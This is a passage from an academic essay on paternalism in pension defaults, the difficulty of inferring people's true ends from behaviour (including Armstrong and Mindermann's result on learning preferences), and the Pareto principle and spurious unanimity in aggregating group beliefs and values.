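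Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance of the increases was lower there than in the much larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues assumed Vanguard's acceptance rates, the estimates rose only to 0.9 percent for the increases alone and 1.1 percent for the combination. *The Edlin factor strikes again*, a blog post from August 2025, reported the findings under a reader's headline that the "crown jewel" of research on nudges had lost 76 percent of its effect. That is fair about retirement wealth, which the default raises only slightly, but it doesn't contradict Madrian and Shea's participation figures, which show that new hires do go along with the default.

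### Catching up and cashing out

These leaks are also evidence about what the workers wanted. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate by Taha Choukhmane that, among workers who stay at a firm, automatic enrolment stops adding to total contributions after the first year, because workers who weren't automatically enrolled catch up. We would expect this if many non-savers had always meant to save but were slow to start. For them, the default brought forward a decision they were going to make anyway, so "correcting the means" seems a reasonable description.

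An American under 59½ who cashes out her pension savings usually pays a tax penalty of 10 percent on top of income tax. She may never have wanted a pension and be taking her money back at the first opportunity. Or she may want one, but the weakness that would have kept her from signing up has now made her spend it. Choi and colleagues point to a model in which present bias makes workers go along with the default and later spend what it saved. Not every cash-out is a choice, since in the years studied an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and post the worker a cheque without asking.

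Borrowing raises the same difficulty. In research that Choi and colleagues cite, extra unsecured debt offset about 20 percent of the pension savings that automatic enrolment created, although the enrolled workers were less likely to get into financial distress. A worker who borrows to keep up her spending may be resisting an end she doesn't share, or she may be making a second mistake about means.

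### The rule that evidence cannot refute an end

According to Julian Le Grand and Bill New, a government acts paternalistically towards someone if it intends to address a failure of judgment on her part and to further her own good. They proposed a rule, which Le Grand restates in *Future Imperfect* (2018), that a government can appeal to the findings of behavioural economics only to defend means paternalism. Their argument applies Hume's asymmetry to policy, since they hold that experiments can show that people go wrong in pursuing their ends, but that ends are a matter of values, which no experiment can support or refute.

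Le Grand applies the rule to Jane, who is 18 and wants to buy cigarettes. The same reasoning applies to an 18-year-old who doesn't want to pay into a pension. If Jane underestimates the risk, the government should tell her the true figure and let her decide. If she knows the figure but cares less about the future than about the present, Le Grand sees little reason to call her wrong, since that weighting is part of her preferences. He is unsure whether the government should step in even when her weighting makes her plans inconsistent over time. He does think stepping in is justified because an 18-year-old can hardly imagine being 65, so she may know the risk and still misjudge how bad the illness would be. Limited imagination is one of four failures of reasoning that he and New identify, along with limited technical ability, willpower and objectivity.

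A government may therefore defend its pension policy by arguing that young people don't know what old age is like, but not by arguing that they care too little about it. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, because a worker who can't imagine being 75 and one who can but cares little about it will both fail to enrol.

Le Grand assumes that most people's main end is as much well-being as possible over their whole lives, and his government agency intervenes when a present gain is smaller than the future loss. But if Jane may weight the future as she likes, the agency can't tell whether she has lost on balance without knowing her weights. If it weights every year of her life equally, it has chosen part of her end for her.

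Le Grand offers another defence that doesn't criticise Jane's reasoning. Suppose we treat young Jane and old Jane as two people. Young Jane's smoking harms old Jane, who is not around to object, so the government negotiates for her. Young Jane wouldn't give up smoking for nothing, so old Jane has to pay her, perhaps through a generous loan that covers treatment for addiction now and falls due decades later. This makes some sense for cigarettes, because old Jane wants healthy lungs and is willing to pay for them. It makes much less sense for pensions, because there old Jane wants money. If young Jane asks for $100 today in return for saving $100, and the loan charges the same interest that the savings earn, old Jane's pension exactly covers her debt.

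### Ends that people would drop

In a footnote, Le Grand acknowledges a contrary view that people misjudge their ends as well as their means, and that this too can justify intervention. On this view, no experiment can show an end to be false, but research might show that people who pursue a certain end usually wish they hadn't once they know more about it or have tried it. The end would then fail by its holders' own standards, and the evidence would be of the same kind that Le Grand accepts for means. Suppose a long study found that people who lived for the present at 25 nearly always regretted it at 60, while people who saved hardly ever did. A government that used this finding to push young workers towards saving would be changing their end, but on the authority of people who once shared it.

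By Le Grand's own principles, if a failure of imagination excuses interfering with Jane's smoking, it should also excuse interfering with her plan of life. Choosing a plan of life takes at least as much imagination as choosing whether to smoke.

However, regret is weaker evidence than the argument needs. The 60-year-old has already had the holidays, so she gives up nothing by wishing that her younger self had gone without them. She may also have changed her mind, as Norma may have when she regretted the pears. The best evidence would come from someone who had lived both lives and could compare them, but no one has. The case is stronger for ends that someone can try for a year and give up, such as living abroad or working for herself, than for a stance towards old age that she can test only by growing old.

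### Does the worker have a definite end?

Means paternalists rely on experiments in which the wording of a question or the choice of default changes what people pick, but these experiments also create a problem for them. To say that a worker has chosen the wrong means, they need to know her end in some detail. Most workers would agree that they value both security in old age and enjoying themselves now, but a contribution rate depends on how much of one they would give up for the other. The worker has probably never had to decide how many dinners out at 30 are worth one more comfortable month at 80. If her answer would depend on how she was asked, she may have no settled figure for the employer to discover.

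Asking what she would want with full information and perfect self-control doesn't help much, because the exercise has to start from some set of preferences, and hers change depending on the question.

The philosopher Sarah Conly, who defends means paternalism, replies that most of the instability seems to affect means. In her view, people know what they want but are unsure how to get it. That sounds right for a worker who can't decide between two similar funds. It is less convincing about how much to save, because choosing a contribution rate means dividing money between the present and old age. In the company Madrian and Shea studied, the default had a large effect on workers' contribution rates.

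Some choices are mistakes even when a worker's ends are vague. That company added $50 to every $100 an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of pay, once she had worked there for a year. Someone who stays with the firm and puts $100 a month into an ordinary savings account, meaning to leave it there until she retires, gives up $50 a month however she weighs the present against the future. Correcting her mistake is clearly means paternalism, and a letter would probably be enough to correct it.

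For the rest, a government can instead promote goods that are useful in almost any life, such as income and health. Welfare states already do this when they tax people of working age to pay for pensions. This may be good policy, but its justification is that most people need an income when they are old, not that the government knows how a particular worker ranks her ends.

This approach has some merit even from the worker's point of view. No single month's contribution determines whether she will have a comfortable old age or a poor one. Each month she decides whether to spend a small sum, and she may never face the larger question. With Save More Tomorrow she comes closer to facing it, because she decides once about many years of pay rises.

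### From nudging to compulsion

If workers are wrong only about means, the case for letting them opt out is unclear. Conly accepts this implication and defends coercion. She thinks that when people reliably choose means that defeat their own ends, a government that forces better means on them gives them more of what they want.

The savings evidence could lead a policymaker in the same direction. Because so much money leaves retirement accounts when people change jobs, Choi and colleagues suggest making savings from old jobs harder to withdraw. They also cite a model in which the strength of present bias varies widely between people. The best system in that model locks up a large share of people's wealth until retirement, almost enough to maintain their spending without other savings.

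Le Grand is more hesitant, because Jane's autonomy may be one of her ends. An agency that wants to serve her ends therefore has to count any loss of autonomy against a policy, and so may prefer a tax or a licence to a ban on smoking.

Being able to opt out also protects people whose ends the planner has misjudged. In the company Madrian and Shea studied, about 14 percent of new hires were not contributing even under automatic enrolment. Some of them may have had debts to clear, a spouse with a good pension, or no wish to save, and the company didn't have to know which. The planner of a compulsory scheme must know this or accept imposing an end on some members while correcting the means of others.

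### One choice and two explanations

Even extensive observation may not supply the missing knowledge. Suppose a worker chooses $100 now over $150 in a year. We can describe her as multiplying the later sum by 0.6, which makes it worth $90 to her, and picking the larger amount.

The 0.6 might measure how much she cares about next year. In that case she is impatient and has chosen well by her own standards. Alternatively, she might care about both years equally, so that the $150 is worth 150 to her, and the 0.6 might measure how much the availability of immediate money distorts her choice. She is then a patient person with a self-control problem, and she has just lost 50 by her own standards. Her choice is the same in both cases, but an employer who overrules her is imposing an end if she is impatient and correcting a means if she is patient.

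We can learn more by offering her a choice in advance, between $100 in one year and $150 in two. If she multiplies a sum's value by 0.6 for each year of delay, the $100 is worth $60 to her today and the $150 is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 150 = $54, so she still takes the smaller sum. If she multiplies by 0.6 only once, however long the delay, the two are worth $60 and $90, and she switches to the $150. Economists call this second pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It leads people to plan to save next year and then fail to do so when the year comes.

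A switch of this kind shows that her rankings conflict, but not which of them expresses her end. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, discuss a woman who in the morning wants salad for lunch but at lunchtime wants pizza. Many economists treat the morning preference as the real one and the lunchtime preference as a bias. Bernheim and Taubinsky reply that the mathematical model equally supports the opposite reading, in which she is happiest living in the moment and thinks too much when she plans. They suspect that favoring long-run plans may be "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their own values on others, and they mention the saying that few people on their deathbeds wish they had spent more hours at the office.

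We also can't settle the matter by asking her which of the two decisions she would rather be bound by. She has to answer before lunch, so we would be asking her morning self again. If we suspected her morning self of over-planning, hearing it choose salad again shouldn't reassure us.

When neither ranking rests on a misunderstanding, Bernheim and Taubinsky would let both count and accept some ambiguity. For a worker who multiplies any delayed sum by 0.6, however long the delay, $170 in a year beats $100 now in both rankings, because even 0.6 × 170 is 102, and $90 in a year is worse than $100 now in both. For any later sum between $100 and about $167, including the $150, her two rankings disagree, and the economist has to leave the comparison open.

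Evidence about how the brain predicts rewards can narrow the range. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite research on addiction that finds a malfunction in the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. Around cues connected with the drug, the system exaggerates the coming reward. That is a reason to discount what an addict chooses in those surroundings, because she is acting on a false forecast. Bernheim and Taubinsky know of little comparable evidence about ordinary impatience, so they prefer the term "present focus" to "present bias".

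### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The trouble with the $100 is an example of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but its argument would apply equally to an economist with perfect records.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. The *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, bias and weakness of will. Her *policy* π is what she would do in every situation. A pair of planner and reward function fits her if p(R) = π, meaning that someone who wanted R and decided according to p would behave as she does. The observer knows π completely and has to work out p and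 R.

Each of these pairs fits the worker who takes $100 now:

| What she values | How she decides |
| --- | --- |
| $100 now at 100, $150 later at 90 | Picks the higher value |
| $100 now at 100, $150 later at 150 | Multiplies later sums by 0.6, then picks the higher value |
| $100 now at −100, $150 later at −90 | Picks the lower value |
| Both at 0 | Takes the $100 whatever she values |

The last row gives the proof of the basic result. For any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. So every reward function fits what the observer has seen, and further observation can't help, because the observer already knows what the worker would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever course the observer follows in acting for her, under some possible set of wants it does at least half as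 much damage as the worst mistake available.

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Surprisingly, this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain the person's behaviour, since running the planner on the reward produces it, so no pair can be much simpler than a bare description of what she does. "She wants nothing and does what she does" is hardly longer than that description, so it is among the simplest explanations. Another of these is that she values each action she takes at 1 and everything else at 0, and always goes for the highest immediate reward, which implies that nobody has ever made a mistake.

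The third row of the table creates a separate problem. If we take the true explanation, whatever it is, reverse every value, and have the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The description grows by little more than two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something from a person who wants the reverse and is perfectly bad at getting it.

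Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that any explanation we would find sensible is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to record the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The theorems hold for programming languages that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" briefly, as ordinary ones can. They don't hold for every language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short.

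### What restores an answer

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

The most common assumption in machine learning is that people are rational apart from random noise. They choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they usually take the best option and seldom make large mistakes. This rules out a worker who seeks the worst outcome, but it misreads anyone whose mistakes are systematic. If we measure value in tens of dollars, a patient worker values the $100 at 10 and the later $150 at 15, and the formula gives her less than a 1 percent chance of taking the $100. If she mistakenly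 takes it every time, the observer concludes that she is impatient, and so treats a regular error as one of her ends.

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman build biases such as short-sighted planning into the model, then infer those biases and the person's preferences together. This helps when the list of biases is right. Another method that Armstrong and Mindermann find promising starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

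Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest a restriction of their own when they consider a theory on which someone always minimises his utility. They say that if the theory has his objectives right, we should be able to imagine some setting in which he acts on them, and that if we can't, we have reason to doubt that they are his objectives. This rules out the theory that a worker who saves little secretly wants to be poor. It is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the restriction is an assumption the observer supplies about what counts as wanting something.

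Asking the worker what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the planner that seeks the worst could produce it as easily as it produces her other choices. Taking her at her word is also an assumption, although a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person over time.

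The stranger rows of the table shouldn't worry a pension planner much, since nobody thinks staff save little because they want to be poor. The dispute is over whether a worker is impatient, or patient with a self-control problem, and the assumptions that exclude the odd cases don't settle it. An employer can still gather useful evidence by asking new staff what they expect their pension to pay, correcting them if they are wrong, and seeing whether they change their contributions. It can also offer them the chance to commit part of next year's pay rise to their pension, and see who accepts. Some workers will still give different answers in January and on payday, and any default the employer sets for them will favour one of their own rankings over the other. That is a good reason to keep opting out easy, so that a worker who prefers the money now can undo most of the damage of a wrong guess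 with a phone call.

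## Two duellists who agree for opposite reasons: combining the preferences of a group

An employer who sets a default contribution has to guess what each worker wants. When the members of a group all ask for the same thing, nobody has to be overruled. But they may still disagree both about what the action will lead to and about which results would be good, and it is then unclear how much their agreement should count.

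In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel. Either can still back down, but if they fight, one will win and the other will die. Call them Grey and Hart, and suppose that each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. Each thinks he has a 0.9 chance of winning, so he expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from the duel. Both want to fight, since backing down would give them 0.

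If Grey's chance of winning is p, the duel is worth 6p − 5 to Grey and 1 − 6p to Hart. It is worthwhile for Grey only if p is above 5/6 and for Hart only if p is below 1/6, so they can't both be right. The two values always add up to −4, so if the men are evenly matched, each can expect −2.

Grey wants Grey to survive and Hart wants Hart to survive, so their ends conflict. Their forecasts also conflict, and the two disagreements cancel out. They share only an implementation preference, and at least one of them holds it while he overestimates his chances by 0.4 or more.

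### What unanimity is worth

According to the *Pareto principle*, if every member of a group prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. "Society" here means whoever judges or chooses on the group's behalf. Grey and Hart both prefer to duel, so the principle implies that society should prefer that they duel.

Much of welfare economics rests on this principle, and it can sound too modest to dispute. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper written in 1997, argues that people tend to confuse it with other ideas. They may confuse it with the democratic idea that a government should carry out what its citizens unanimously decide. But a unanimous vote doesn't always reflect a unanimous preference, because citizens can all vote tactically for a candidate whom some of them like least. People may also confuse the principle with the idea that society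 should choose whatever makes everyone better off. The duel shows the difference, because both men prefer to fight although, at any given odds, the fight is a bad prospect for at least one of them.

Mongin starts from the idea that someone who chooses for a group needs reasons. People's preference for something isn't itself a reason, just as a man's taste for books is no argument for spending more on libraries. So the person choosing has to look at why they prefer it. She can adopt their reasons if those reasons agree, but if they contradict each other, she can't adopt them all, and the Pareto principle gives her no way to choose between them. Mongin calls agreement based on contradictory reasons *spurious unanimity*. The person choosing may still approve what everyone wants, but only because she has sided with some of them. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't justify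 the duel by pointing to the men's agreement, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens of the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect only a little extra convenience from it. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Mongin thinks the organisation should not justify the funding by their agreement, since one group or the other is wrong about what the bridge will do.

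In another version, everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the end of the old ways but regret the comfort, because they think poor people who are better off will demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" feel the opposite about both effects. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Mongin considers this agreement spurious too, which would mean that conflicting ends can undermine unanimity even when nobody has a false belief.

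The argument is less convincing here. Suppose each group assigns 5 to the effect it likes and −2 to the other. Each then gains 3, and nobody will discover later that she was wrong about the bridge. Ordinary trade works in much the same way, since the baker prefers the money and the customer prefers the bread. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, write that people commonly accept trade based on different tastes "because tastes cannot be wrong", whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. Mongin's argument still applies to some extent if the cynics and sentimentalists are judging what is good for the country, because an official can't learn from two contradictory judgments whether losing the old way of life is good or bad. But if people are only saying what they want for themselves, a difference in ends is usually a good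 basis for a deal.

### From shared odds to an impossibility

When people share the same beliefs, the Pareto principle works well. John Harsanyi proved this in 1955 for options that are lotteries with known probabilities. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does so too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

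U₀ = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, sum this up by saying that rationality and the Pareto principle together imply utilitarianism. The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. If Grey and Hart both accept that they are evenly matched, and society weights them equally, the duel scores −2 − 2 = −4. Neither man wants to fight any more, so the negative total matches their preferences.

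Harsanyi's assumption about probabilities is strong, because many political disagreements are about what will work. As Gilboa and colleagues observe, everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get them. Leonard Savage's decision theory lets each person have her own probabilities, but the Pareto principle then causes problems.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that its decisions always satisfy the Pareto principle. They prove that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets these conditions, so the group must adopt one member's probabilities and ignore everyone else's.

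Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reaches a similar result without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. The proof assumes that society's preferences obey Savage's axioms, as the individuals' do, and that people agree about at least one comparison. It also assumes that their probabilities or their utilities are independent, meaning that nobody's are a weighted combination of other people's. The weak Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option to another, then leads to a form of dictatorship in which one person's probabilities or utilities become society's. The strong principle also applies when some people are indifferent, and under it no solution exists unless everyone has the same utilities or everyone has the same probabilities.

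The duel shows how a dictator emerges. Suppose society's probability that Grey will win lies between Hart's 0.1 and Grey's 0.9, and that losing now counts as −8.9 instead of −5. Each man still expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 8.9 = 0.01, so both still want to fight and the Pareto principle still requires society to approve. Suppose society adopts Grey's beliefs completely and gives 99 percent of the weight to Grey's utility and 1 percent to Hart's. On Grey's beliefs, Hart can expect 0.1 − 0.9 × 8.9 = −7.91. Society's total is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 7.91, or about −0.07, so it rejects the duel. However small the weight on Hart's utility, society will reject the duel if the loss is close enough to −9. Society can therefore approve every duel that both men want only if it adopts both the beliefs and the values of one man.

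Much smaller disagreements lead to the same problem. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and Sam puts it at 0.3, so both think it will probably stay dry. Now suppose they can bet on whether it rains or two fair coins both land heads. Ruth gives this a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, and Sam gives it 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475, so each would be happy to bet against the other at even odds. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, if two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity.

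### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the Pareto principle is too strong. They call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its results, and they apply the principle only to comparisons between lotteries. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. The duel is not a lottery in this sense, so society need not follow Grey and Hart's agreement.

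They prove that this restricted principle holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its probability is a weighted sum of their probabilities, with probability weights that add up to one. The result about probabilities is surprising because the restricted principle covers only options whose odds everyone already agrees on. The theorem assumes that society and all its members maximise expected utility, that utilities are bounded, and that any event with a positive probability can be divided into less probable ones.

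The weights on beliefs need not match the weights on values. A society could count everyone's welfare equally while giving more weight to the forecasts of people who know more. If it weights Grey and Hart equally on both beliefs and values, it gives each an even chance of winning and rejects the duel. Under the theorem alone, society could also give Grey all the weight on both and approve the duel, so ruling out dictators requires further conditions.

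Gilboa and colleagues argue that the impossibility results depend on a principle people should not accept. They had a political reason for wanting to challenge these results. If nobody could combine the preferences of a whole society, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent the minority.

A deeper difficulty is that outcomes in these models are final only by definition. Mongin reports that John Broome and others made this criticism of economists who reject the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects but keep it for outcomes. Suppose two ministers both prefer peace to war, one because she expects peace to open the borders and the other because he expects it to keep them closed. If the model lists "peace" as an outcome, their agreement looks genuine, but it is as spurious as the agreement about the bridge. The reliability of an agreement about ends therefore depends on how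 those ends are described, and Sunstein's objection that people want even apples for the sake of something else applies to groups as well.

### Two people who are each missing half the evidence

People can also share their values and the relevant probabilities and still agree on the wrong action. In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2019) describe a card drawn at random from a pack that contains one joker. The chance of a red suit is 0.49, of a black suit 0.49, and of the joker 0.02. Alice and Bob can bet on a suit card or on the joker, and will split the winnings equally. Both prefer to bet on a suit card.

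Alice then privately learns that the card is not black, and Bob privately learns that it is not red. Alice now gives red a probability of 0.96, Bob gives black the same probability, and each gives the joker 0.04. They agree that the card is very probably a suit card, and they want the same thing, so under the restricted Pareto principle, society should bet on a suit card. But the card must be the joker, because it is neither black nor red.

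Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*, because each person lacks the information that the other has. Averaging their probabilities of 0.04 still gives 0.04, while the correct probability is 1. A defender of averaging could reply that it is meant for the opinions people hold before they receive private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that this distinction is partly a matter of convention, and that the opinions people bring to a policy debate usually already reflect private information.

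Alice and Bob could solve the problem by talking. In an earlier example with balls drawn from an urn, Mongin shows that two people can correct a shared mistake once they hear each other's judgments, because each can then work out what the other must have seen. A planner can sometimes do this for them. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that anyone who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle also knows enough to pool their information. In this case, it is enough to know that Alice gives black a probability of zero and Bob gives red a probability of zero.

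Mongin and Pivato prefer their own theorem, in which society's utility is again a weighted sum of individual utilities. Society shares its members' probabilities on one source of uncertainty, where they all agree. On another source, where they may differ, society's probabilities have no fixed connection to theirs. The theorem therefore treats ends and beliefs about means very differently, because society has to take its values from its members but can get its factual beliefs elsewhere. This avoids the mistake about the joker, but the theorem doesn't specify where society can find better probabilities.

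### Should anyone stop the duel?

A government can refuse to count Grey and Hart's agreement as a reason for the duel without interfering with them. Stopping them, however, looks paternalistic, especially if each knows how confident the other is. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) raises the issue of paternalism for two investors who both know they are trading purely because their beliefs differ, and whose trade costs nobody else anything. Duffie also asks why policy should treat beliefs differently from the other things that shape people's attitudes to risk. A regulator would also have to distinguish a bet from a trade that looks the same but protects one party against a loss.

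Spurious unanimity affects how much weight a shared preference should have, not who has the right to decide. A town council can refuse to build a duelling ground, however many duellists request one, without claiming the power to arrest them. Grey may also have ends that the numbers leave out. If he would rather risk death than live with having backed down, part of what he wants is to fight, and correcting his estimate of the odds may not change his mind.

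Another worry is that a planner who blocks a trade must think her own forecast is better than the traders'. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012) propose a "belief-neutral" test that avoids this. The planner knows somebody's beliefs are distorted but doesn't need to know whose, because some speculation loses value overall whichever belief is correct. The duel's total, for example, is −4 at any odds. But to get that total she must add Grey's gains to Hart's losses, which assumes she can measure them on one scale.

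The test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* doesn't need such a scale. It counts a unanimous preference only if a single belief could give everyone a reason for it, even if nobody holds that belief. Insurance can pass even when the homeowner and the insurer disagree about the risk of fire, because there may be some estimate of the risk at which both would gain. The duel fails, and so does a $10 bet between friends who care only about the money, because at any shared odds one friend's expected gain is the other's expected loss. Failing the test shows only that the agreement isn't evidence that both sides benefit. Failure is a poor reason for prohibition, since few people would want to ban the friends' bet.

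*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* suggests that a consistent regulator has very little room to act. It sets three conditions, and the only policy that meets them all is to allow everything. First, the regulator should not object to trades between people with identical beliefs. Second, if it accepts several unrelated trades of that kind, it should accept them together. Third, if it accepts two unrelated trades together, it should accept each alone. The third condition seems the easiest to question, because a regulator might accept a package in which a useful trade makes up for a foolish bet, but still object to the bet by itself.

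### People who are unsure of the odds

In the results so far, each person has one exact probability for every event. More recent work allows people to be less certain. In Truman Bewley's model, a person has a set of plausible probabilities, and ranks one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under all of them. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that society can follow the Pareto principle and still give everyone some weight only if at least one probability belongs to everyone's set. If Grey puts his chance of winning between 0.4 and 0.9, and Hart puts Grey's chance between 0.1 and 0.6, their sets overlap, and neither is now sure enough of winning to prefer the duel.

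Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that when people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others, society has to ignore somebody unless everyone puts the same probability distribution among the most plausible. If Grey's single best guess is 0.50 and Hart's is 0.51, society must ignore one of them, even if the ranges of figures they find credible overlap almost entirely. The theorem assumes, among other things, that for each person some pair of outcomes matters to her and to nobody else.

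A difference of 0.01 wouldn't lead anyone into a duel where losing is five times as bad as winning is good. But the Pareto principle covers every option, including bets designed around tiny differences, like the one about rain and coins. So the theorem is better read as another argument for restricting the principle than as proof that nearly unanimous groups can't make fair decisions. Nakamura also concedes that the preferences in the model can be intransitive: someone might rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, without ranking A at least as high as C. It is controversial whether society should ever judge in that way.

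*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) finds spurious unanimity among people with the same set of beliefs. Ann and Bob are politicians considering a reform. Keeping the status quo gives each of them 0. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in another it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the state that favours Ann has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. If that probability is 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, and if it is 0.2, Bob expects 10, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform.

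Society need not share a doubt just because all its members have it. Ann's doubt comes from the high end of the range and Bob's from the low end. Their average payoff from the reform is −20 in both states, so a society that weights them equally should prefer the status quo whatever the odds. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if society always shares the doubts that all its members have, it can take account of several people's tastes only if those people have one exact probability in common; otherwise, a single person's tastes decide everything.

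They avoid this result by requiring society to share a doubt only when people agree about which outcomes are better. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in the good state and −70 in the bad one, so that it breaks even when the good state has a probability of 0.7. Ann puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. If society used only 0.8, it would adopt the reform despite their shared doubt. Under the new rule, whenever society pairs one of Ann's probabilities with one of Bob's, it must treat at least one figure in the range between them as plausible. For Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.3, any such figure is below 0.7, so society can't say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo either.

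### Facts to converge on and values to trade

Tomasik (2013) makes a similar distinction in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, arguing that facts are the same for everyone but values differ from person to person. Factions that disagree about facts should move towards a common view, because each side's opinion is evidence for the other side. If their values conflict, neither side has discovered an error in the other, so they should compromise.

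Grey and Hart need only the first remedy. When Grey learns that Hart is just as confident, and Grey has no reason to think himself the better judge, he should become less sure of winning. If he now puts his chance of winning below 5/6, he no longer wants to fight. Hart can reason the same way, and neither has to change his preferences about the outcomes.

To illustrate conflicting values, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing with animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if this eliminates most habitats. Each side values full control at 100 and defeat at 0, and has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 to each. Suppose the ecologists care most about large animals and the diversity of species. The welfarists could remove the 60 percent of suffering animals that matter least to the ecologists, and keep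 some of everything else. Each side might then get about 60 for certain, without having to persuade the other of anything.

Tomasik adds several caveats. Working through a disagreement takes time and effort, so people can often move only part of the way towards each other. Not everyone accepts that reasonable people should start from the same probabilities, and some religious believers don't accept this way of reasoning at all. Many present conflicts are also at least partly about facts, such as whether gun control reduces violent crime, but people attach their values to the answers. Convergence also shouldn't mean that everyone thinks alike, because groups that try different ideas may learn faster, and someone has to show why a common opinion is wrong.

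It can even be a mistake to be the only one who gives way. In Tomasik's example, Alice thinks there are 180 countries in the world, Bob thinks there are 210, and the correct number is 195. Their team uses the average of their views. If both hold firm, the team uses 195. If only Bob moves to 195, his own view becomes correct, but the team's figure falls to 187.5. They would do best to both move to 195, which would make both their views and the team's figure correct.

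Better beliefs can also harm other people. If a terrorist group settles a factual disagreement with the American government about how to build a dirty bomb, it chooses better means and everyone it threatens is in more danger. Correcting someone's means helps her reach her ends, but that is a reason to do it only if others can accept those ends.

The terms of a compromise depend on power. In Tomasik's account, a faction can expect a share roughly in line with its chance of winning a fight, and both sides have reason to bargain even if neither gives moral weight to what the other wants. This is a reason to handle conflicts of value differently from disagreements about facts, but it doesn't give valuational preferences any authority of their own. A faction that could never win would have nothing to bargain with, however much its members cared about their ends.

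## Voters choose the goals, specialists choose the policies

A vote usually combines a judgment about ends with a judgment about means. A woman who votes for a higher minimum wage wants low-paid workers to have more money, and she also believes that the law would give it to them. If her judgment about the goal deserves more authority than her judgment about the policy, a political system could try to pursue the goal without deferring to her on the policy.

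The political philosopher Thomas Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson have each worked out a system in which citizens have the last word on society's goals and people who know more about consequences choose most of the policies. For both of them, authority means the right to decide.

### Christiano's division of labour

Christiano set out the idea in his book *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and explained how experts fit into it in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). He starts from the economist Anthony Downs's argument that a selfish voter has no reason to study policy, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. Christiano adds that unselfish voters can't study much of it either, because they have jobs and families and are entitled to some rest. He asks what role such people can manage that still leaves them "in the driver's seat".

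He answers that voters can choose the basic aims, meaning everything society values for its own sake and how much of one value it will give up for another. These aims can include limits on what the state may do as well as goals for it to reach.

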